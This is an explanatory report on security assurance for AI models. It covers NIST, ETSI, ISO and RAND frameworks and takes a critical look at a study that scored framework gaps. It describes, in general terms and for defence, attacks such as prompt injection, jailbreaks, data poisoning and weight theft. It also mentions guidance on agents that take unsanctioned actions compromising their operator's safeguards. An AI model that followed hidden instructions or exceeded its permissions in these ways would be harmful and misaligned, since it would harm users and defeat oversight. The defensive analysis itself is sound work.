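# Security assurance of AI models under responsible-AI frameworks, before and after release

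## Principles, controls and evidence: the background

Security assurance for an AI model means showing, with evidence, that the model and the system around it withstand attack as well as their owner claims. The claim usually starts from a responsible-AI framework, a document of principles and recommended practices for trustworthy AI in which security is one of several aims. A prominent example comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that writes technical standards and guidance. NIST lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including "secure and resilient", fairness and privacy.

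NIST's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) calls a system secure if it can maintain confidentiality, integrity and availability through mechanisms that prevent unauthorised access and use. This means outsiders cannot read what they should not, nobody can tamper with the system, and it works when people need it. A resilient system can withstand unexpected adverse events, or at least fail safely.

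The definition is sensible, but it gives an auditor little help in judging a particular model, such as a customer-service assistant that a retailer has built on a model rented from a developer. The auditor has to find out who could copy the model, who has tried to attack it and how hard they tried, and whether anyone kept a record.

### Responsible-AI frameworks

Governments, international bodies and companies all write such frameworks. *Responsible AI Question Bank* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024) describes the main ones. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary government framework for any sector. The EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence is a self-assessment checklist for organisations. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard is the company's own rulebook, with a supporting template for assessing the impact of each system. Lee and colleagues, at Australia's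 national science agency, CSIRO, had earlier reviewed 16 frameworks for assessing AI risk and found that they relied mainly on the assessor's subjective judgement. They also warn that yes/no questions encourage box-ticking unless each answer comes with evidence.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) has four functions, which recur throughout the literature:

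- Govern: set policies, assign roles and make leaders answerable for decisions about risk.
- Map: establish what the system is for, what it consists of (including parts from other suppliers) and what could go wrong.
- Measure: test the system and track its risks, before deployment and regularly afterwards.
- Manage: decide which risks to treat first, treat them, and respond to incidents.

Govern applies across the whole organisation, while the other functions can apply to a single system. Each function is divided into categories and subcategories. Under Measure 2.7, the subcategory on security, security and resilience need only be "evaluated and documented". NIST describes the framework as "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive" and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate. There is a case for this, since the same document has to serve both a hospital and a toy maker.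 But each organisation then has to choose its own controls and pass mark, and an auditor has to judge those choices as well as the results.

NIST is revising the framework. The White House asked in July 2025 for the removal of references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, according to the online edition of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023); security is not on that list. A presidential order of September 2026 told federal agencies to replace "AI" with "super intelligence" or "SI", as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, so an "SI system" in newer US documents is an AI system.

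### What there is to protect

A model has more parts worth attacking than the model file alone.

| Asset | What it is | An attack on it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The text, images or records from which the model learns | Data poisoning: someone tampers with the data so that the model learns behaviour the attacker wants |
| Model weights | The learned numbers that make up the model | Theft: an intruder copies the file and now has the model |
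| Software and model supply chain | Code, datasets and ready-made models from other suppliers | A downloaded model contains harmful behaviour that an attacker planted |
| Inputs | Everything the model reads: questions, documents, web pages | Prompt injection: a document contains hidden instructions, which the model follows against its user's wishes |
| Outputs | Everything the model produces | Jailbreak: a cleverly worded request gets an answer that the safeguards should prevent |
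| Tools and credentials | The mailboxes, databases and passwords the model can use | An attacker who has gained influence over the model uses its mailbox to send out private files |

The rows of the table are connected, because a thief who holds the weights can study them at leisure and prepare stronger attacks on the inputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI, makes this point and sorts attacks by whether the attacker wants to stop the system working, corrupt its results, extract private information or, with models that generate content, misuse it (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Prompt injection appears under all four headings, so testing whether hidden instructions can corrupt an answer does not show whether they can leak a customer's file. In November 2026 NIST published a draft of a new edition that concentrates on agents, the AI systems that take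 actions through tools (NIST, 2026). The last row of the table matters most for these systems.

### How a model differs from ordinary software

A reviewer can read the access rules a programmer writes into conventional software, but a large model's behaviour, secure or not, comes from training, which adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs fit the data. Vassilev and colleagues trace the new routes of attack to this statistical, data-based nature. NIST adds that testers have difficulty determining what to test. Changes during training, even unintended ones, can also fundamentally alter a model's behaviour, so a test result for one version does not automatically apply to the next.

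Many models also give different outputs to the same input, because the software picks each word partly at random, so a model can pass a test and still be vulnerable to the attack tested. Suppose each attempt at an attack has an independent 1% chance of success. A test of ten attempts will find nothing with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, while an attacker who makes 500 attempts will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. A report that no attack succeeded is therefore nearly worthless as evidence unless it gives the number of attempts.

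Repairs to AI models are also less dependable than repairs to conventional software. A programmer who adds a missing check closes that particular hole. Model builders usually respond to a jailbreak by training the model on examples of it or putting a filter in front of the model, but either fix may block the wording that testers found and still miss a paraphrase. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that supports continuous monitoring and updating as the security model for AI systems.

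AI models still need ordinary security, because their weights are files on servers with passwords. An intruder who finds an unprotected storage account can access its files without knowing anything about machine learning.

### Assurance, audit, certification and testing

People use the words testing, audit, certification and assurance loosely, and a supplier may offer one when the customer needs another. Testing means running a system under stated conditions to see what happens. Red-teaming is the kind of testing in which authorised attackers look for weaknesses before real attackers do. In an audit, someone inside or outside the organisation examines evidence, including test results, against stated criteria. Certification is a certifying body's formal statement that an organisation or product meets a published standard. Testing, audits and certification all serve to provide assurance, which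 is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a stated claim about security is true.

A certificate may cover less than a buyer supposes. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, so a certificate against it does not show whether a given model resists a given attack.

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) distinguish audit from assurance more sharply. Borrowing from accounting, they use "audit" for a check, mostly of outcomes, that takes place after deployment and looks for fault. Assurance also covers the process, continues throughout a system's life and aims at improvement, with audits as one part of it. They acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for this wider activity. Whichever term is used, the wider sense is more useful for security, because an organisation may have noticed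 no theft even though it has no controls to prevent one.

They define a third party as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that would include another department of the same company, so anyone who relies on a "third-party" report should ask who employed the assessor and who paid.

Auditors assess both the design and the operation of a control, which is a specific measure that prevents, detects or limits an attack. Design effectiveness is whether the control would do its job if it ran as described. Operating effectiveness is whether it ran that way throughout a period. For example, a rule that staff who leave lose their access within a day is well designed, but if ten people left last year and two of their accounts still worked a month later, its operation failed. A control can also operate well but be badly designed, as when a company keeps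 complete logs for a storage server but has none for a second server that holds a copy of the same files.

### From principle to evidence: access to model weights

Turning a principle into something an auditor can check takes five steps. Access to a model's weights is a good example, because anyone who copies the weights has the model.

NIST's principle is that mechanisms should prevent unauthorised access and use. Everyone can agree to it because it commits them to little.

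A requirement restates the principle as a claim that could prove false. An example is that only the eleven people and four automated services on an approved list can read this model's weights, and that nobody can move a copy out of the secure network alone. These figures are invented, but a real requirement needs figures and names of this kind.

Developers then use controls to meet the requirement. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is voluntary guidance that NIST wrote with the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA. It advises developers to give an AI agent only the access its task needs, a rule known as least privilege, and to find and restrict the channels through which anyone could copy model weights. These measures were intended for agents that exceed their instructions during training and evaluation, but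 they also work against a dishonest employee or an intruder. A developer can add other controls, such as requiring a second person to approve every export and capping how much data can leave the storage servers in a day.

Next, a tester has to try to break the requirement by logging in with an account that is not on the list, requesting an export without the second approval, and searching for stray copies in backups and on researchers' machines. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that both people and AI systems attack such controls before the developer deploys them, with AI attackers used only where a stray action could not harm critical systems. Testers should spend as much time searching for copies as trying to log in, because securing one copy does not help if another is unprotected.

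The last step is to retain the evidence: the approved list at the start and end of the period, the access logs, the approvals, and the test reports, including failures and repairs. An auditor can then sample perhaps twenty exports from these records and ask for the approval behind each. The auditor can also check when the account of each person on the personnel department's list of leavers was closed. A screenshot of the settings page taken on the morning of the audit is evidence only of the control's design and its operation that day.

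Even a complete chain of this sort covers only the file. In an attack called model extraction, someone who never touches the file sends the model many queries and uses the answers to build a substitute that performs about as well. Developers can limit queries and watch for suspicious ones, but Vassilev and colleagues caution that motivated, well-resourced attackers can get around such defences. Extraction therefore needs its own requirement and tests, and a named person should accept in writing any risk that remains (the residual risk). Where a builder publishes the weights for anyone to download, the requirement concerns integrity rather than secrecy. The customer has to show that the copy it runs is the one the builder published, for example by comparing the file's digital fingerprint with the published one.

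### Evidence across the lifecycle

Some evidence must be collected early. While gathering data, a builder can record where each dataset came from and who was able to change it; two years later that history may be impossible to reconstruct. Training produces logs of who handled the code and the saved copies of the weights, which are worth stealing once the model performs well. Before release, the organisation records the results of attack tests, the decision to release and the risks it accepted. During operation, it adds monitoring records, incident reports and the results of new tests after each update. At retirement, it should be able to show that it has deleted the copies it no longer needs and cancelled the model's credentials.

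Internal use is the stage an audit can most easily miss. A developer's staff may work with a model for some time before its release to intended users, on company systems and with company passwords. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's rules or safeguards. They count incidents during development and evaluation as well as in use, but exclude actions that result from prompt injection, because an attacker gave the instruction. An auditor who wants a complete account of incidents before release therefore needs to ask for records of both control incidents and prompt injection.

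Evidence from before release also goes out of date. Vassilev and colleagues describe three real cases of data poisoning. In 2016 users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter, in less than 24 hours. Attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and others fed altered samples of ransomware to VirusTotal, a service that identifies malicious files. In every case the attackers prepared their material after the initial release and relied on the system to keep learning from new data, so even a thorough inspection of the original training data would not have found the poisoning.

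### Model builder, application builder and customer

In the retailer's case, one company trained the model and another built an assistant on it. Often a third company buys the finished application. Each controls different things, so each must provide different evidence.

| Party | What it controls | Evidence it owes |
|---|---|---|
| Model builder | Training data, weights, training code, the model's built-in safeguards | Attack tests for the exact version, known weaknesses, notice of changes and incidents |
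| Application builder | Instructions to the model, filters, and the tools it can use | Tests of the whole application, a list of everything it can reach, the remaining risks |
| Customer | Who uses the application, and which data and accounts it connects to | Checks before purchase, reviews of access, reports of incidents back to the supplier |

One organisation may fill several of these roles, and the duties of each role depend on how the model is delivered. A customer that rents a model over the internet relies on the builder to guard the weights. If the customer downloads the model instead, it has to guard its own copy and install any later corrections itself.

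Knowledge of a model's risks tends to get lost between the teams and companies that handle it. Gupta and Galinkin (2020) observed in *Green Lighting ML* that the engineers who put a model into service often do not know its details, and so do not know its weaknesses. NIST recognises a similar problem between companies. A developer may not disclose how it measured risk, and a deployer may not realise that its own use creates risks the developer never considered. Under NIST's framework, organisations should document the remaining risks for those who acquire a system downstream, and monitor the systems they acquire. The division of duties is still unsettled. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants, and its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters that still need clarifying.

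Suppose the retailer's assistant can read customers' emails and issue refunds. The model builder has tested the model against hidden instructions, but without the refund tool attached. The application builder has tested the refund tool, but only with emails that contained no hidden instructions. Both reports are accurate, but nobody has tested the assistant with an email that contains a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The contract should name the party that runs that test.

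## What the frameworks say about security, read line by line

NIST asks organisations to have security "evaluated and documented" but leaves them to choose the controls. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) tries to count such gaps. Between May 2023 and May 2024, five researchers read every line of three frameworks: version 1.0 of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework; the AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator; and ALTAI, the EU's self-assessment list. They recorded 136 security concerns and concluded that 69% to 80% of the serious ones remain "unaddressed". The list of concerns is useful, but the researchers misinterpret the percentages.

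### How the researchers arrived at 136 concerns

The researchers counted a recommendation or policy as a concern if carrying it out as written could weaken security, for instance by exposing sensitive data or letting in unauthorised users. Each researcher read the documents alone and noted the section, phrase and problem. They then compared notes and discarded any item they could not agree on.

They assigned each remaining concern to one of four root causes:

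- Under-defined process: the text lacks instructions that people need to do the job securely. NIST's framework, for example, leaves it unclear how to retire a system that came from another supplier.
- Ambiguous specification: readers can interpret the wording in different ways. NIST does not define "acceptable limits".
- Data vulnerability: a gap could lead to a data breach. The ICO toolkit suggests that organisations map where their data flows, but does not require it.
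- Unenforceable control: nobody could enforce the measure as written. NIST advises "regular tracking" of how people and AI systems interact, with no frequency or method.

| Root cause | NIST | ICO toolkit | ALTAI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-defined process | 32 | 9 | 19 | 60 |
| Ambiguous specification | 20 | 8 | 5 | 33 |
| Data vulnerability | 16 | 11 | 4 | 31 |
| Unenforceable control | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
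| All concerns | 78 | 30 | 28 | 136 |

To check their consistency, the researchers calculated Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.88 for the NIST framework, 0.84 for the ICO toolkit and 0.90 for ALTAI, all above the 0.8 that the researchers treat as high reliability. These scores show that the readers applied their definition in much the same way, but not that the definition picks out real weaknesses, since five people can agree to flag a vague sentence that does no harm.

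Four industry experts then checked a subset of the concerns, weighted towards the severe ones, each spending about 65 minutes. An expert could confirm a concern (having met it at work), call it plausible (not met, but possible) or reject it, and three of the four had to agree on a finding. After this check the researchers excluded twelve concerns, nine of them about NIST's framework. Under the ICO toolkit, organisations should consult their data protection officer about the legal basis for using data. The researchers had called this advice unenforceable, but the experts convinced them that an organisation can enforce it by documenting each consultation.

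### The scores, with a worked example

Each concern received a risk score:

risk score = probability × severity

Each score is probability, from 1 (unlikely) to 5 (frequent), multiplied by severity, from 1 (negligible) to 4 (catastrophic). For example, the ICO toolkit makes its data map optional. If a reader considers a resulting leak likely (4) and critical (3), the score is 12 out of a possible 20, which the researchers class as high risk. The average score was 10.54 for NIST's framework, 10.10 for the ICO toolkit and 9.21 for ALTAI.

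The headline percentages come from a second formula, the "compliance-security gap percentage":

gap = (concerns rated high or extremely high ÷ all concerns) × 100

Of the ICO toolkit's 30 concerns, the results table lists 3 as extremely high and 16 as high, so the toolkit's gap should be 19 ÷ 30 × 100 = 63.3%.

The formula gives the share of concerns that the readers rated severe. The researchers call these severe concerns "unaddressed", but the formula does not measure whether anyone has addressed them. The denominator includes only the problems that the readers found in the text, so it leaves out any risk to AI systems that they did not record. The measure can also rise when a framework improves. NIST's framework has 49 severe concerns out of 78, or 63%. If NIST fixed twelve of the minor ones and changed nothing else, its gap would rise to 49 out of 66, or 74%.

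### Errors in the published figures

The results table gives 78 concerns for ALTAI and 28 for NIST's framework. The chapters on the two documents, the root-cause counts and the summary table in the quantitative analysis all give the opposite. The two rows in the results table are almost certainly swapped, so anyone who cites it will attribute NIST's concerns to ALTAI.

Putting the rows right does not rescue the percentages.

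| Framework | Severe concerns in the results table | Gap by the formula | Published gap | Severe concerns needed for the published gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | 49 of 78 | 62.8% | 69.23% | 54 |
| ICO toolkit | 19 of 30 | 63.3% | 80.00% | 24 |
| ALTAI | 17 of 28 | 60.7% | 75.00% | 21 |

The researchers may have used two definitions of "high". Their risk matrix, a grid adapted from the US Army, rates a likely but moderate concern as medium, while the definition given with the gap formula rates it as high. Four or five such concerns in each document would account for the difference. This is a reconstruction, and it does not explain why the discussion chapter gives NIST's gap as 56.41%, which would be 44 concerns out of 78. By the severity counts in the results table, the three frameworks are within three percentage points of each other, which is too small a difference to justify calling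 the ICO toolkit the worst.

Two further metrics have a more basic fault. The "root cause vulnerability score" is the share of a document's total risk score that comes from one root cause. The shares for any document add up to 1, so their average is always one quarter with four root causes and one third with three, whatever the readers found. The researchers publish these averages, 0.25 for NIST and the ICO and 0.33 for ALTAI. They read ALTAI's higher figure as a sign of concentrated weakness, but it is higher only because ALTAI has three root causes instead of four.

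The "attack vector potential index" multiplies each root cause's share of the concerns by its share of the risk score and adds the results. This measures how far the concerns cluster under one cause. Squaring and adding the shares of the concerns alone reproduces ALTAI's published value: (19/28)² + (5/28)² + (4/28)² = 0.51. A framework with a single trivial concern would score 1, the maximum. ALTAI's 0.51 reflects only that most of its concerns are under-defined processes, so it does not support the researchers' conclusion that ALTAI is the most exposed to attack.

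### Vague guidance and security failures

These errors don't invalidate the counts, but not all of the counts are of security problems. The researchers illustrate the harm that ALTAI's under-defined processes might do with the algorithm that graded British school-leavers in 2020 and IBM's Watson for Oncology, which gave doubtful advice on cancer treatment. For ambiguous wording, they cite an Amazon recruiting tool that undervalued women. These were failures of fairness, accuracy or oversight, and no attacker was involved.

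Other examples are real security failures, such as the 2015 theft of data from the health insurer Anthem. The study cites that theft in its chapter on NIST's framework, but NIST released version 1.0 in January 2023, so the framework's wording cannot have contributed to it. Workshop slides from the same research group, *Security-First AI Governance* (Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025), go further and state that 55 AI security breaches in 2023 involved compliant systems. For the number 55, the full study cites a news article whose headline refers to "AI incidents", a broader category, and does not mention compliance. Neither the study nor the slides identify an organisation that followed one of these frameworks and suffered a breach as a result.

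The researchers adapted their method from a 2020 audit by Rock Stevens and colleagues, who found 148 issues in three conventional digital-security standards. That is more than the researchers found in the three AI frameworks, even though security was the main purpose of the conventional standards. The totals are not strictly comparable, because the documents and readers differed, but a long list of concerns is evidently normal when people read any standard this closely.

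Length also affects the totals. The summary table labels the NIST document as the Playbook, in which NIST collects suggested actions to accompany its framework. A longer text with more suggestions gives a reader more phrases to question, and the researchers link NIST's higher count to its broader coverage.

### Sixteen frameworks compared

A wider but less detailed review is consistent with the root-cause counts. In *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023) compared the 16 frameworks from the CSIRO review mentioned earlier, which they had collected in November 2022. Nine came from government agencies and the rest from companies, non-governmental organisations and similar bodies.

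Nine of the 16 frameworks explicitly cover "privacy protection and security", which the reviewers treat as a single principle. A framework could therefore count as covering this principle through its rules on personal data, without mentioning stolen weights or poisoned training data. *QB4AIRA* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2023), a question bank that the CSIRO group later built from five frameworks, uses the same combined heading for 46 of its 293 questions.

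The frameworks were much better at naming risks than at explaining what to do about them. Only five of the 16 specified measures to reduce risk. Seven mentioned such measures without specifying them, and four had none. Two mentioned residual risk. One of these, from the Australian state of New South Wales, covers it only with the question "Are there any residual risks?", to which an organisation can answer no and do nothing further.

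Xia and colleagues also found that only NIST's framework, ALTAI and the New South Wales framework addressed the people who procure AI. Most of the frameworks they reviewed therefore had no guidance written for a retailer that rents its model.

The findings of the review and the later audit sometimes differ on the same text. Xia and colleagues place ALTAI among the five frameworks that specify measures against risk, whereas the auditors attribute 19 of the 28 concerns they found in it to missing instructions. Both can be right, since a text can name a measure without explaining how to carry it out. The review is also four years old and covered a draft of NIST's framework that predates version 1.0.

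The more recent *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) finds a similar pattern in U.S. federal documents. It measures how often the documents address each type of risk and in how much detail. They address system security more often than most social, economic and environmental risks, but most documents that mention a given risk provide only limited detail about it.

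### Frameworks compared with known attacks

Another way to test a framework is to compare it with what attackers do. The usual reference is MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of tactics and techniques used against AI systems, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. Madhavan and colleagues matched the gaps they had found to ATLAS tactics. For example, they matched an unclear policy on passwords and other credentials to "Credential Access". Connecting a vague sentence to something an attacker might try helps an organisation decide which gap to close first, but it does not establish that any organisation has left the gap open.

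The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), from a company that sells security products, notes that the ATLAS catalogue relies on documented attacks and prescribes no controls. A framework could therefore match every entry and still miss an attack that nobody has recorded.

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 security and governance frameworks against 193 threats to systems in which several AI agents work together. The highest-scoring framework, which the software-security group OWASP wrote specifically for agents, reached 65.3% coverage.

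That figure needs caution. The team used generative AI to draft the list of threats, and a certified practitioner reviewed it. To keep the list new, they instructed the model to explain how each threat differed from risks that NIST and others had already documented. A framework that concentrates on those documented risks was therefore scored against a list meant to exclude them. Separately, the scoring may inflate the percentages for all 16 frameworks. Nguyen and colleagues used a three-point scale with an expected minimum average of 2, which suggests scores from 1 to 3. If they divided by 3 to get the percentages, a framework that covered none of the threats would still receive 33%.

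### How specific should a framework be?

The 136-concern study argues that frameworks should contain prescriptive, enforceable controls. Its best argument is that people read vague words in their own favour. If a framework doesn't define "regular", a company that reviews its logs once a year can claim to comply, and an auditor has no agreed standard for disputing the claim.

Two of the three frameworks, the ICO toolkit and ALTAI, were never meant to be security standards. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* acknowledges that they exist to protect rights or promote trustworthy AI and do not fail at those tasks, but it objects that many organisations use them as security guides anyway. If so, the organisations bear much of the fault. The study cites other publications for this habit and does not measure how common it is. NIST's framework covers risk more broadly, but NIST deliberately kept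 it general.

General wording also lasts longer. A rule that only approved people may read a model's weights stays valid when thieves change their methods, whereas a list of jailbreaks to block may be out of date within months. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, calls for standards that are measurable and stay closely connected to changing threats.

An organisation can also draw on more than one document. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, argues that AI is essentially software, so general standards such as ISO/IEC 27001, which covers information security management, can reduce some AI risks if specific guidance explains how to apply them. ENISA accepts that this approach has limits, and RAND's *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* gives a reason for them. Most of the 31 classes of AI vulnerability it identifies differ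 fundamentally from ordinary software flaws, and many can be only partly patched. The audit of the three frameworks does not cover such combinations of documents, because the researchers assumed that an organisation would apply each framework perfectly and in isolation.

Few organisations could collect and combine the available AI guidance themselves. *Harmonizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) merges more than 7,000 recommended practices from 52 reports into one framework. *Operationalizing AI Guidance*, by their colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), then collects over 1,200 resources to connect such recommendations to practical detail.

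Xia and colleagues offer the most convincing way to settle the dispute. They accept abstract frameworks if concrete assessment techniques support each high-level measure and managers understand what the assessment produces and what it requires, including people and resources. They object to what they call "trivialized concreteness", where a framework looks detailed but gives engineers nothing they can act on. For example, its instructions might be to identify and mitigate several listed sources of a problem, with no solution for any of them.

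On this view, a framework can keep its principle short and general if it points readers to a separate document of controls and tests, which experts can revise as attacks change. RAND's proposal to organise AI security around structural weaknesses instead of attack techniques would help keep that second document stable, since a weakness usually outlasts any one method of exploiting it. The case against NIST's framework is then weaker than the figure of 78 concerns suggests, but a company that adopts the framework without choosing its own controls still has only general principles.

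### From missing instructions to insecure systems

A close reading of a framework can show that an instruction is missing, which other readers can check against the text, but not that the framework's users have insecure systems. Madhavan and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their slides, where they describe their results as design-stage risks, not audits of deployment.

Suppose two companies adopt NIST's advice on regular tracking, but one checks its assistant's logs every morning and the other checks them every December. An intruder could go unnoticed for almost a year at the second company. To find out whether vague frameworks lead to weaker security, researchers would have to go beyond counting phrases and either attack the systems of organisations that follow different frameworks, or compare their breaches over several years while allowing for differences in size and budget.

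An auditor can still use the 136 concerns, because each vague phrase marks a decision that the framework leaves to the company. Someone at the company should have decided what "acceptable limits" are for this model, how often "regular" is, and who will cancel a supplier's access when the contract ends. The auditor can ask for those decisions in writing, with dates and names. If the company has made none of them, its own controls have a gap, however good the framework is.

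## Standards and laws that name specific controls

Several newer documents name the controls that responsible-AI frameworks leave unspecified, but as of December 2026 they are at different stages. ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and computing, has finished a security standard for AI. NIST is still drafting its selection of AI controls, and the EU has postponed the rules that would legally require cybersecurity for high-risk AI systems.

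### Controls from NIST's existing catalogue

US federal agencies choose their security measures from SP 800-53, a NIST catalogue of more than a thousand controls and refinements. Each has a code, such as AC-06 for least privilege. NIST is now writing overlays for AI, each a selection of controls from the catalogue with guidance for one kind of system. The project's home page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025), lists five planned subjects: generative assistants, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers.

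The work appears to be late. NIST planned to release drafts of an overview and the predictive overlay by June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027. As of early December, the project page still has only an annotated outline, which NIST (2026) circulated before a workshop in January.

The outline covers 11 controls for predictive AI, such as a model that screens job applications. Under least privilege, NIST suggests giving each training pipeline and monitoring agent a unique identity and limiting each service account to particular datasets and model files. An auditor can check both measures. The entry on vulnerability scanning calls for a scan at deployment, after significant changes to the model, and at intervals the organisation defines. NIST's earlier advice on "regular tracking" also left the frequency to the organisation.

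The outline doesn't change the mandatory wording of any of the 11 controls. It adds explanatory discussion to all of them and a recommended scanning schedule to one. An auditor could cite the new AI guidance but might struggle to fail a company that ignored it.

Without waiting for NIST, Kressel, Perrella and colleagues at MITRE (2025) published *SAFE-AI*, which identifies 100 SP 800-53 controls that AI affects and matches them to threats, mostly from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue. *SAFE-AI* divides a system into its environment, software platform, models and data, because the same control can require different work in each. It also describes the residual risk for every threat. For example, access controls make it harder to destroy a model but do not stop an insider who has legitimate access.

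Kressel and colleagues also supply interview questions for assessors. One is how the organisation marks its models so that it can recognise a stolen copy. Most of the suggested answers are templates with a blank for the method, which can be filled with any method. The questions therefore help an assessor cover the relevant topics, but the assessor still has to decide what counts as a pass and ask for proof.

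NIST's broader Cyber AI Profile applies the Cybersecurity Framework, NIST's list of security outcomes for a whole organisation, to three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) published a preliminary draft in December. Comments closed in January 2026 and NIST held three working sessions in April and May, but in mid-November the project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". Such a profile can help a company decide which outcomes to work on first, but the company would turn to an overlay or SAFE-AI for the controls themselves.

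### The UK code and the ETSI standard

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is a voluntary code with 13 principles, from staff training to the disposal of old models. Four-fifths of consultation respondents supported the plan. The government intended the code as the basis for an international standard, and ETSI published a first version in April 2025. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the full European standard, followed in December with largely the same wording. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. The UK government has promised to update its code to match.

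Both documents assign duties by role. Developers create or adapt a model, system operators deploy it, and data custodians control the data it uses. The retailer from the earlier example is a system operator, and also a developer if it adapts the model. The UK code probably doesn't cover a firm that sells models without developing or deploying them.

In the ETSI standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Of its 72 numbered provisions, 49 contain at least one "shall" and 23 contain only recommendations. Many of the requirements are specific enough to audit. For example, developers and operators must publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities and must write, test and maintain an incident plan. Developers must keep non-public training data inside their training and development environments.

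The recommendations are concentrated in the provisions on testing and on monitoring behaviour, where an auditor most needs evidence. Seven of those ten provisions are recommendations rather than requirements. Operators must log what the system and its users do, but analysing the logs is only recommended, so a company could meet every requirement without reading them. Using independent testers and repeating security tests after a major update are also optional.

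Some requirements are also too general to test as written. Developers must give confidential model weights "proportionate" protection, and they must design AI systems to withstand adversarial attacks. ETSI recognises that AI systems will carry a higher level of risk even after controls are in place, so the second requirement cannot reasonably mean that every attack must fail. The company has to specify which attacks the system should withstand and how much attacker effort it should resist.

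### What an ISO certificate covers

The certificate buyers are most likely to see is for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. The organisation assesses its risks, decides how to treat them, carries out internal audits and has senior managers review the results. An annex lists 38 reference controls, and the organisation records in a statement of applicability which ones it uses and why it leaves out the others. An outside certification body then examines the system. The certificate usually lasts three years, with a check each year.

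Suppose a company tests a model with 20 jailbreaks and four succeed. It records the result, a manager accepts the risk under the company's own criteria, and the company sets a review date. The certification auditor finds that the record is complete and the company followed its procedures. The company can still receive its certificate because the auditor has judged how it manages risk. A buyer who wants to know whether the model resists attack needs the jailbreak results.

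The certificate's scope may also exclude the product the buyer wants, so the buyer should ask for the scope and the statement of applicability. Annual checks may be too infrequent, since a developer may update a model several times between them. In January, ETSI (2026) announced a specification for continuous, automated assessment, arguing that audits at a single point in time are no longer sufficient for AI systems that change through updates and retraining.

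ISO/IEC 27090, published on 14 October 2026, is meant to help organisations of any size understand, detect and mitigate security threats specific to AI (ISO/IEC, 2026). According to ISO27001security's independent guide, *ISO/IEC 27090*, the standard covers at least a dozen threats, including data poisoning, model theft and prompt injection, with about a page of advice on each. It contains guidance rather than requirements, so an organisation cannot sensibly claim certification against it.

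ISO27001security criticises ISO/IEC 27090 for largely disregarding accidents and insiders. This is a serious omission for model weights, which a dishonest employee may be able to copy without attacking the system. A company with a certified management system could still use the standard to choose which attacks to test for, and include the results in its internal audits.

### RAND's security levels for model weights

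RAND, an American research organisation, took a different approach to the theft of weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues identified 38 ways to steal them and defined five security levels by the attackers each level should be able to stop:

- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional hackers making opportunistic attempts.
- SL3: cybercrime groups and insiders.
- SL4: routine operations by the most capable state hacking organisations.
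- SL5: the same organisations' highest-priority operations.

They recommend a preliminary set of measures for each level. Their general recommendations include that developers keep all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems, reduce the number of people with access, and run programmes against insider threats. For the highest level, they propose physical limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so that copying a very large file would take too long to be practical.

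A security claim is much easier to examine when it names the attacker. A developer that claims SL3 should be able to show what happened when testers acted as dishonest employees, whereas "our weights are secure" could mean almost anything. However, RAND does not certify the levels, and a developer that refers to them in its own safety framework may be the only judge of whether it has reached one. The levels also cover only theft of the weights, so a model whose weights are at SL5 could still follow hidden instructions in an email.

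### Status, certification and evidence

| Document | Status in December 2026 | For whom, and at what stage | Certificate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST overlays | Outline only; final versions planned for 2027 | Users and developers of AI, from training to maintenance | No | Assessment records for the selected SP 800-53 controls |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft under revision | Any organisation, when setting priorities | No | A comparison of current and target outcomes |
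| SAFE-AI | Published April 2025 | System owners and assessors, when selecting and assessing controls | No | Interview answers and the records behind them |
| UK government code | Voluntary, published January 2025 | Developers, operators and data custodians, from design to disposal | No | Inventories, audit trails, risk assessments and test results |
| ETSI standard | European standard since December 2025 | The same roles and stages as the UK code | No scheme in the standard itself; a companion specification covers conformance assessment | As for the UK code |
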